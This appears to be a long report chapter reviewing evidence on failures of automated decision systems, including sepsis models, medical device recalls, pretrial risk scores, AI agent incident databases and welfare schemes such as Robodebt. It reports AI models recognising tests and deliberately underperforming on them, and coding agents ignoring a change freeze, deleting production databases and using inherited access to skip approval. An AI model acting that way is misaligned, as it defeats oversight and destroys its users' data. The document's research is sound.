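*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which models had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that a model can often recognise a test, but not that it behaves differently when it does. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when trained or instructed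 to. Because the researchers induced this behaviour, their experiments do not show how often it arises on its own.

A model that behaves the same way everywhere may still fail on a task that closely resembles those it was tested on. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment with business consultants, using an earlier generation of AI. The AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not. They therefore want organisations to approve a model for a particular use instead of in general, and to keep monitoring it after release.

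Kapoor and Narayanan note that a common recommendation for detecting leakage is to first run the model on a small scale in real conditions. The model then has only the inputs available in actual use, so leaked answers can no longer improve its results. But such a trial would not expose a wrong label if the organisation judged the results by the same label. A health system that kept measuring costs, for example, would have found that its software worked as intended.

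## Observational studies of systems in use

Studies of systems in use show that a model's accuracy can differ so much between hospitals that the model needs a separate check at each one. Their results conflict on whether delegating decisions to a system improves outcomes. In one American city, most judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score would have done, but in a Wisconsin county, the judges did better than the score alone would have done.

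### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

In 2018, Epic Systems released a proprietary model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

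Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but it caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to follow up alerts in about 38 stays to find one patient whose treatment was late. The model scored 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

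Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this is the kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

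Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good). A hospital would have had to check its own records to know where it fell in that range.

### A better version that still needs local testing

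Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, replacing a fairly simple formula with a large set of decision trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis under a clinical definition.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly what Epic had reported, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Epic had changed the label, the type of model and the local training at once, so the study can't show which change helped most.

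The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available. The model is reliable in that hour only with a blood count. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. Staff also deal with individual alerts, and accuracy is lower per alert than per patient. Only one alert in 21 to 35 came in the 12 hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

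The alerts may also have influenced the results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt staff to do both. Only the new version's alerts reached staff during the study, so this effect would favour the new version. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level, which suggests that any such effect was small. But the same definition excluded patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the researchers could not count the worst failures.

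By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Even after a fault is published, it remains undiscovered at hospitals whose managers haven't read the study or don't believe it applies to them.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recall records cover far more systems than any one validation study. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require the company to test the device on patients before selling it.

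*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

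Most of the recalls involved devices with no reported clinical validation. Their odds of recall were 2.8 times those of devices with reported validation (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, for example, they would have recalled about 10% of those without it.

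A second analysis, published in 2026, found a weaker association. It covered 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. Among devices not yet recalled at a given time, those with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies (the hazard ratio). So if companies recalled 2% of the devices with published studies in a year, they would recall about 2.8% of those with missing information.

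The uncertainty range for that ratio was 0.84 to 3.52. Devices with reports of incorrect use had a hazard ratio of 3.33, with a range of 0.97 to 10.71. Both ranges include 1, which means no difference, so the analysis does not establish that either factor is linked to recalls. It also doesn't rule out a large effect of either.

The two studies are compatible. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are close when an event is rare, and the studies' ranges for missing clinical evidence overlap widely. A true ratio of 2 would fit both. The studies also classified devices differently, and a company may have validated a device without publishing the results, in which case the device would have no reported validation.

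### What recall records miss

Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because tested and untested devices differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall even after the researchers adjusted for validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that their devices are in more hospitals, so more people have a chance to find a fault.

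Time on the market also matters, because devices that have been on sale longer have had more time to fail. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this only roughly, by separating devices cleared since 2020 from older ones. The hazard ratios account for it better because they compare the rate of recalls over time.

Recalls include only faults that someone has discovered. A company that neither tests its device before release nor monitors it afterwards may have no recalls because nobody has looked for faults. The studies understate the danger of poor testing if such companies are common, but overstate it if regulators and hospitals watch untested devices more closely than tested ones.

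Many recalls also have nothing to do with data or models. In a separate review of 691 AI devices, the reasons for recalls included a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease that showed up on head scans.

That review also looked at monitoring after release. The FDA had cleared the oldest of the devices in 1995, and its database held 489 reports of problems with them. The reports involved 36 devices and included 30 injuries and one death. The Michigan researchers found 1,709 missed sepsis cases at one health system in less than 11 months. The contrast suggests that reports capture very few wrong outputs, although the two counts measure different things and a missed case does not always lead to injury. Staff notice when a scanner breaks down, but they may never learn that a model should have raised an alert.

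Even so, regulators can use reports to decide which devices to examine. Companies had recalled 39% of the devices with reported problems, compared with 4% of the others. Some of the reports may have come after the recalls, so the difference doesn't show how much warning the reports gave.

Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the 2025 study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the rules don't require them. Dai suggested that a device could lose its clearance after five years if it has no public clinical data or other proof that it works in practice. This would also catch devices whose performance worsens as hospitals change, which a one-off test before sale would miss.

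### Judges who can ignore the score

Courts offer better evidence on delegation because many of them give judges a risk score and record whether the judges follow it. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) note in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that the vast majority of places with such tools treat them as advice. The judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial and whether they must pay bail first.

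A risk score's influence on judges can fade, as it did in Kentucky. A study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. An evaluation that stopped after the first few months would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

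How the software presents its output also affects decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a change in Kentucky that added recommendations in some cases while the risk predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps by reducing the blame if a released person reoffends. If so, adding a recommendation leads judges to delegate more in practice, even though their legal powers stay the same.

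Two randomised trials measured how much judges change their decisions when they see a score. Both used the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The assessment uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. Local rules then turn the estimates into a recommendation.

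*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties. Both trials randomised whether the judge saw the score and its recommendation. The Utah agreement rates below are calculated from the shares that Imai and colleagues report.

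| | Dane County | Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation, score hidden | 69.9% | about 42% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, score shown | 75.5% | about 48% |
| Judge stricter than the recommendation, score shown | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation, score shown | 17.1% | 5.6% |

Judges went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and about half in Utah, but showing them the score raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. Most of the agreement in Dane County would have occurred anyway, because judges there often made the recommended decision without seeing the score.

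### Whether the overrides were right

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override a risk score, because courts see only the outcome of the decision the judge made. If a judge requires bail from someone whose score supported release, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it. In Utah, 14.8% of such people were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of people for whom the judge and the score agreed on release. The judges may have recognised that the first group was riskier, or bail may have affected how people behaved. Imai and colleagues point out that bail could prevent an offence by one person, provoke one by another and make no difference to a third. Raw arrest rates can't show how often each of these happened.

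A randomised trial can still show whether seeing the score reduces errors. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases without the score and releases 700 people, of whom 100 offend. In another 1,000 cases, the judge sees the score and releases 720 people, of whom 110 offend. Because the cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. The judge released 600 of them without the score and 610 with it, so seeing the score spared 10 people unnecessary bail. But it also led to the release of 10 more people who offended, so the total number of errors did not change.

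Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in Dane County when judges saw the score. They also calculated that if the recommendations had taken effect automatically, the score would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mostly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

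Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached the opposite conclusion about most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used a different, locally developed score. In the 37,855 cases they studied, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge releases more risky people than a strict one, and so sees more misconduct even if their judgement is equally good. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. To estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, they extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone with scores in a given range. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

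By this measure, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released people by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they may have cared about other things. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

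Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar kinds of cases, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a person could afford bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

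The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. To remedy the problem by letting only those judges override, a court would need many more cases per judge or another way of testing their judgement.

The conflict with the Dane County results may arise partly because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations. In cases where judges saw them, the recommendations were for bail about 35% of the time, while the judges required it about 26% of the time. A score can rank people well and still produce bad decisions if officials set the threshold too low. The places, scores and judges also differed, and neither study observed a court that let the software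 decide. Before delegating more decisions to software, a court would need to test its own threshold against its own judges.

### Why these studies rarely measure opacity

To measure the effect of opacity, researchers would need to compare people using the same system with and without access to its workings. Field data seldom allow that comparison, because a company usually gives all its customers the same information. Both versions of Epic's sepsis model are proprietary, so the improvement between them is not evidence about the effect of secrecy. The newer version is more accurate, though probably harder to interpret. The recall studies looked at clinical evidence and at companies or reported problems, but did not compare devices by how well users could understand them.

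The courts' scores were fairly open. Judges in the Public Safety Assessment trials received a printout or file listing all nine inputs, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had training in how the scoring worked. Both groups still overrode many recommendations, and most of the judges in the city did it poorly. Hidden inputs can't explain those mistakes, but the studies don't show whether the judges would have done worse with a secret score.

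The Michigan researchers found the sepsis model's failures by comparing its scores with patients' records, which did not require access to its internal workings. Explaining why its performance varies between hospitals is harder. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the second version's uneven results, including where patients caught their infections and how quickly hospitals run blood tests, but their study could not isolate the effect of any of them. A health system could test more directly whether seeing the inputs behind each score helps staff, by showing those inputs on randomly chosen wards and comparing how many false alerts and missed cases staff catch there and on other wards.

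## Incident records and official inquiries

Some of the worst documented harm from decision systems came from rules simple enough to apply by hand. In Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa, officials had evidence of a fault years before a court or government acted. These findings come from inquiries and court cases, which each reconstruct one failure in much more detail than incident databases provide, though the databases cover far more systems.

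### Sorting 695 incidents with AI agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified incidents from two public databases that collect press reports of AI failures. They searched 3,754 records for agents, read the reports behind 950 candidates and kept 695. They removed the other 255 because the system was not an agent, had caused no actual harm, or had failed in a way that did not involve the people dealing with it. Their definition of an agent is broad, covering voice assistants, companion chatbots and a car's driver-assistance system as well as autonomous coding tools.

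The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in every step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched. To check consistency, two researchers coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure.

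There are 12 types, and one incident can belong to several.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role it was acting | 63 | 25 |
| Users could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
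| The agent went beyond what the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had consequences | 114 | 38 |
| Users saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Users could not undo or repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 |
| Permissions given for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
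| Users became dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues treat this as a property of their categories, not a finding about agents. They also draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, because the databases contain only reported incidents. Even the type that leans most towards high autonomy, where users saw the problem too late, may partly reflect that a deleted database is more likely to make the news than most failures.

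### What changes when the agent acts alone

Wang and colleagues reviewed the incidents by type and concluded that greater autonomy changes how far the harm spreads and whether it can be undone. Two incidents involving unnoticed errors illustrate the difference in reach. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report containing invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The errors were confined to one document, and an outside academic found them. A coding agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

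The best-known case of damage to a user's own data occurred in July 2025. A company founder was building software with Replit's agent and had put a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that deleted the company's live production database. The founder found out only afterwards. If the agent had only suggested the commands, they would have had no effect until the founder ran them.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests, and nothing prevents it from violating the prohibition. A technical limit, such as an account without permission to delete data, would be stronger, but only if someone has set it correctly. Another company's coding agent, Cursor, used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but could also delete data. It erased the production database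 and its backups in about nine seconds. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person approval its changes would normally have needed. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Some of the people harmed had never used the agent. One agent, while testing what it could do on a booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that member's place.

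These incidents fit the idea that delegation increases both the number of errors and the harm each one does. They are weak evidence for it, though, because many of the high-autonomy cases involve coding tools with access to live systems, while many of the low-autonomy ones involve chatbots. Some low-autonomy incidents were also severe, including suicides by people who had become dependent on a companion chatbot that could only talk.

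### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

In July 2016, Australia's welfare agency began using software to find people it had overpaid in earlier years, a scheme the press called Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the agency used the tax office's annual figures. Unless people entered their own fortnightly income, the software spread the annual amount evenly across fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported at the time.

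Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average the year's A$26,000 in earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight and count that amount as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The agency would then demand money back.

Filtering the data would not have prevented the fault, because the data were accurate but were used to answer the wrong question, as with the health-cost records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Averaging income over a year works for people who earn steadily all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year seldom do.

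The agency had compared its records with tax data for more than a decade before Robodebt. The older programme identified about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most serious. Under Robodebt, the agency sent 169,000 debt notices in about six months, about 17 times the rate at which staff had investigated cases. A discrepancy that staff would previously have had to investigate now became a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips older than the tax office tells people to keep.

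Of these cases, this one comes closest to a comparison in which delegation changed and the data stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the government also wanted to save money and shifted the burden of proof, and the older programme may have raised some incorrect debts too.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay 470,000 wrongly issued debts, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about A$1.9 billion, including cancelled debts. A Senate inquiry heard letters from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices.

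Robodebt is useful for comparing the three conditions because model complexity cannot explain what happened. The arithmetic was simple enough for anyone with a calculator to check. But the notices did not show how the agency had calculated the debt or when the overpayment had supposedly occurred, so the scheme was opaque to recipients even though the officials who ran it understood it. A more informative letter would have cost almost nothing and would have helped people who still had their payslips. People who had lost them would have understood the mistake but still been unable to prove it.

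### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model trained on past claims. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and claims with high scores went to an official who received no reasons for the score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Neither the officials nor the parents could see why the model had given a claim a high score, so this case is a better example than Robodebt of opacity weakening a human check.

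But people made many of the accusations without the model. In 2013, after reports that Bulgarian migrants had abused the benefits system, parliament demanded stricter action, and the government set up a team to look for childcare agencies that helped parents commit fraud. In April 2014 the authority classified 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. A judge had found no fraud at the agency in 2012, and visits to 16 of its childminders had produced no evidence either.

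In many such investigations, officials assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were guilty and 20% innocent, and treated all of them as guilty. Even if the assumption had been right, this would have meant punishing about 63 innocent parents in Eindhoven. Officials later referred 200 of the people they had labelled fraudsters to prosecutors, which led to 15 convictions and eight settlements, far below 80%. The other 177 were not necessarily innocent, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a benefits decision does.

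Under the law, about 8,000 parents could have to repay their whole benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an undeclared change in income. Parents whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence also lost access to the standard payment plan, under which the state stopped collecting any remaining debt after two years.

It isn't clear how many of the 26,000 came to the authority's attention through the model. The scandal is good evidence that harsh penalties and collective suspicion ruined families, but weaker evidence of how much the software added to the harm. Even a fully transparent model would not have changed the 80% assumption or the repayment rule.

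### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 who cannot support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about $23. Since August 2022, applicants have had to show that they have no more than R624 a month to live on.

Two automated checks tested whether applicants were poor enough. One searched government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, for signs of income. The other measured how much money had come into the applicant's bank account that month and rejected anyone over the limit. If the results conflicted, the bank check took precedence.

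In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), ruled against both the database checks and the bank check. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People stayed listed after their circumstances changed, and the grants agency did not check why a name was there. The bank check treated every deposit as income, so if a neighbour paid R700 into an applicant's account to have groceries fetched from town, the applicant would lose that month's grant. Like averaging in Australia, the rule is simple to follow, but software that added up the deposits perfectly would still reject the wrong people.

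The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of income available for a programme of this size. It warned that ignoring loans and gifts would raise the programme's cost by up to R60 billion a year, and said that people wrongly excluded could appeal. The court agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients, which is not a legitimate purpose for a safeguard. The appeals were also of little use because applicants could not submit new evidence. The government conceded in court that this made the appeals too narrow.

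Nobody has established how many eligible people the checks rejected. The organisations that brought the case cited 2021 research suggesting that the government had turned away 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. That estimate covers an earlier version of the rules, and the court did not adopt it as a finding.

The fall in the number of recipients doesn't measure wrongful rejections either. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, identifies the digital application process as the cause of a drop from 16 million recipients at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. But new regulations in April 2022 also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded people even if every check had been accurate.

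The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people were receiving the SRD grant by then.

### nH Predict and the 90% error rate

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict harmed anyone. The software estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of about six million other patients. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the American insurance group, built it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the public insurance programme for older people.

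In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealthcare. One, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that the AI tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

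*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article by a critic of the insurers, describes internal documents that suggest the tool was more than advisory, contrary to the insurer's description. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the software, whatever their formal authority. The lawsuit has survived a major legal challenge, and the company has had to hand over internal information, but neither development shows that the allegations are true.

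The most widely repeated allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on appeals, alleging that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals.

Nobody examined the other 99,800 denials. Judging by the appeals alone, the share of all 100,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 denials), if all the unexamined ones were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. People with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true share of wrong denials. But some of the frailest patients may have had strong cases and been too ill to pursue them.

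A reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong, since an appeal may include medical records the insurer had not seen. Even the true share of wrong denials would not be the system's error rate, which also depends on the predictions that did not lead to a denial.

High reversal rates are normal in Medicare Advantage, so the 90% is not by itself evidence of a bad algorithm. Potter reports that insurers in the programme denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023, whether or not they used software like this. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. This may indicate a wider problem. If every reversal corrected a mistake, more than 9% of all the denials were wrong, not counting any wrong denials that nobody appealed.

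South Africa has the opposite pattern. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that organisations challenging the grant rules told the court that 99% of appeals failed. The same organisations put the error rate of the system's databases at 33%. Both figures are claims, but they could easily both be true, because applicants could not add evidence and an appeal would usually repeat the original mistake. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore not a reliable measure of a system's errors, since it depends as much on who appeals and on what terms as on how good the system is.

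To estimate the share of wrong denials, independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of them, including ones that nobody appealed.

### The four systems compared

The entries for nH Predict in this table are allegations.

| System | Opaque to whom | How tested | How much authority delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | People who received notices, but not officials | A pilot in 2015; in 2017 the ombudsman was still calling for a full evaluation | The software raised a debt unless the person disproved it |
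| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, and the officials who reviewed high-risk claims | Officials had no data behind their assumption that 80% of suspects were guilty | The model chose claims for review; officials decided, under a strict repayment rule |
| South African grant | Applicants, who could not tell which deposit or old record had counted against them | The government kept using databases that it accepted were unreliable | The checks rejected applicants automatically; appeals allowed no new evidence |
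| nH Predict | Patients and the public | Not established | Staff decided, but had to stay within 1% of the prediction |

Trivial rules were enough to cause harm on a very large scale in Australia and South Africa. In every case, the affected people did not know how the system reached its decisions. The opacity these systems share comes from what the organisations chose to tell people, so interpretability research cannot reduce it.

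Testing the software's arithmetic would not have caught the fault, which was to treat annual income as fortnightly income and deposits as wages. The most likely way to find it before launch would have been to work out by hand what each person was owed in a few hundred real cases and compare the results with the software's. This would have cost far less than a settlement of A$1.9 billion.

The four cases differ more than their reputations suggest in how much decision-making the organisations delegated to software. The software's output took effect by default only in Australia and South Africa. Dutch officials and American insurance staff formally made the decisions. In all four cases, the affected person had to get the error reversed, usually with less information than the organisation had and while already short of money or in poor health.

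In these cases, the errors that drew complaints also saved the operator money, a feature not among the three conditions. The Senate inquiry into Robodebt noted that the harder it was for people to prove their real income, the more the department recovered. The government would probably have noticed within months if Robodebt had instead paid 470,000 people too much. In South Africa, the Treasury cut the grant's annual budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell. An insurer likewise pays less when a patient's stay is shorter.

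### Faults that officials already knew about

In these cases, the fault often continued long after someone had found it, whereas under the formula for harm in the theoretical discussion, a fault ends when it is discovered.

Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt in April 2017, nine months after the scheme began. The report recommended that the department reassess its debts and warn people that income averaging could be less accurate. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, 31 months after the report. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme existed.

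In the Netherlands, an employee who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016 repeatedly told a supervisor that the authority was treating people unfairly. One of the authority's lawyers reported unlawful conduct in 2017, but neither warning changed anything. Parents who went to court also failed at first, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019.

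South Africa's grants agency called its own bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports. By October 2021, more than three years before the High Court ruled, officials had told researchers that the employment data were one to two years out of date.

The time to discovery consists of the time it takes anyone to notice the fault and the time it then takes to reach someone able and willing to stop it. Better monitoring shortens only the first. In these three countries, the second delay caused much of the damage, and clearer models would not have shortened it because the people who raised the alarm already understood what was wrong.

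In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. One model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the company took about two months to detect and report it.

### What the records leave out

Incident databases don't record how many times AI systems are used, so they can't show how often incidents occur per use. Wang and colleagues found 242 high-autonomy incidents, but nobody knows how many tasks people gave to such agents over the same period. The rate of recorded incidents would be about one in 4,000 tasks if people gave them a million tasks, or about one in four million if they gave them a billion.

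The incident count is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified as agent incidents. At that rate, the two databases contain about 230 more, so the study covers roughly three-quarters of the agent incidents in them. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of failure types is fairly complete.

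Many incidents never reach either database. In one comparison, 20 incidents in the first and 16 in the second had "agent" in their titles, but only six appeared in both. If the two had collected incidents independently, that overlap would imply a total of about 53 such incidents, of which they had recorded 30. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on press coverage and so tend to miss the same cases, and the estimate leaves out incidents that nobody told a journalist about.

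The records also lack details that would help separate the three conditions. Reports seldom show whether the agent needed approval for its actions or ran in the background, so Wang and colleagues used only two levels of autonomy.

Inquiries are detailed but examine only failures, because governments do not commission them for systems that worked. All four decision systems put the burden of correcting errors on the affected person, but this would not explain the failures if most benefits agencies and insurers do the same and cause little harm. A fair comparison would start from a list of all the automated benefit checks in use, including those with no reported problems, and test whether checks with slow or narrow appeals wrongly reject more people than the rest.

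## What audits find and what they miss

An auditor can show that a system is wrong too often by checking a few hundred decisions by hand, which would cost little for many benefit systems. Finding out why it is wrong usually requires access to the data or the model. Audits required by law have often neither shown how often a system is wrong nor explained why. New York City has required employers to audit some hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published an audit, and the law does not require them to fix the problems an audit finds.

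### Three kinds of audit

An audit of documents and process covers test reports, staff instructions and complaint records. An audit of outputs compares the system's decisions with the correct ones, or its results for one group with those for another, without examining the system's internals. An audit of data and internals covers the training records, the code and the model itself.

| Kind of audit | Opacity | Poor data and testing | Delegation |
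|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and process | Shows what the organisation tells staff and affected people | Shows whether anyone tested the system, and on whom, but not whether the results were right | Shows who may override the software, what targets staff must meet and what an agent has permission to do |
| Outputs | Does not explain decisions | Shows how often the system is wrong, and for whom, but seldom why | Shows how often staff correct errors, if the records keep both the software's output and the final decision |
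| Data and internals | Can help the auditor explain decisions, but not the person affected | Can reveal a wrong label, leaked answers or planted records | Shows little about how staff use the system |

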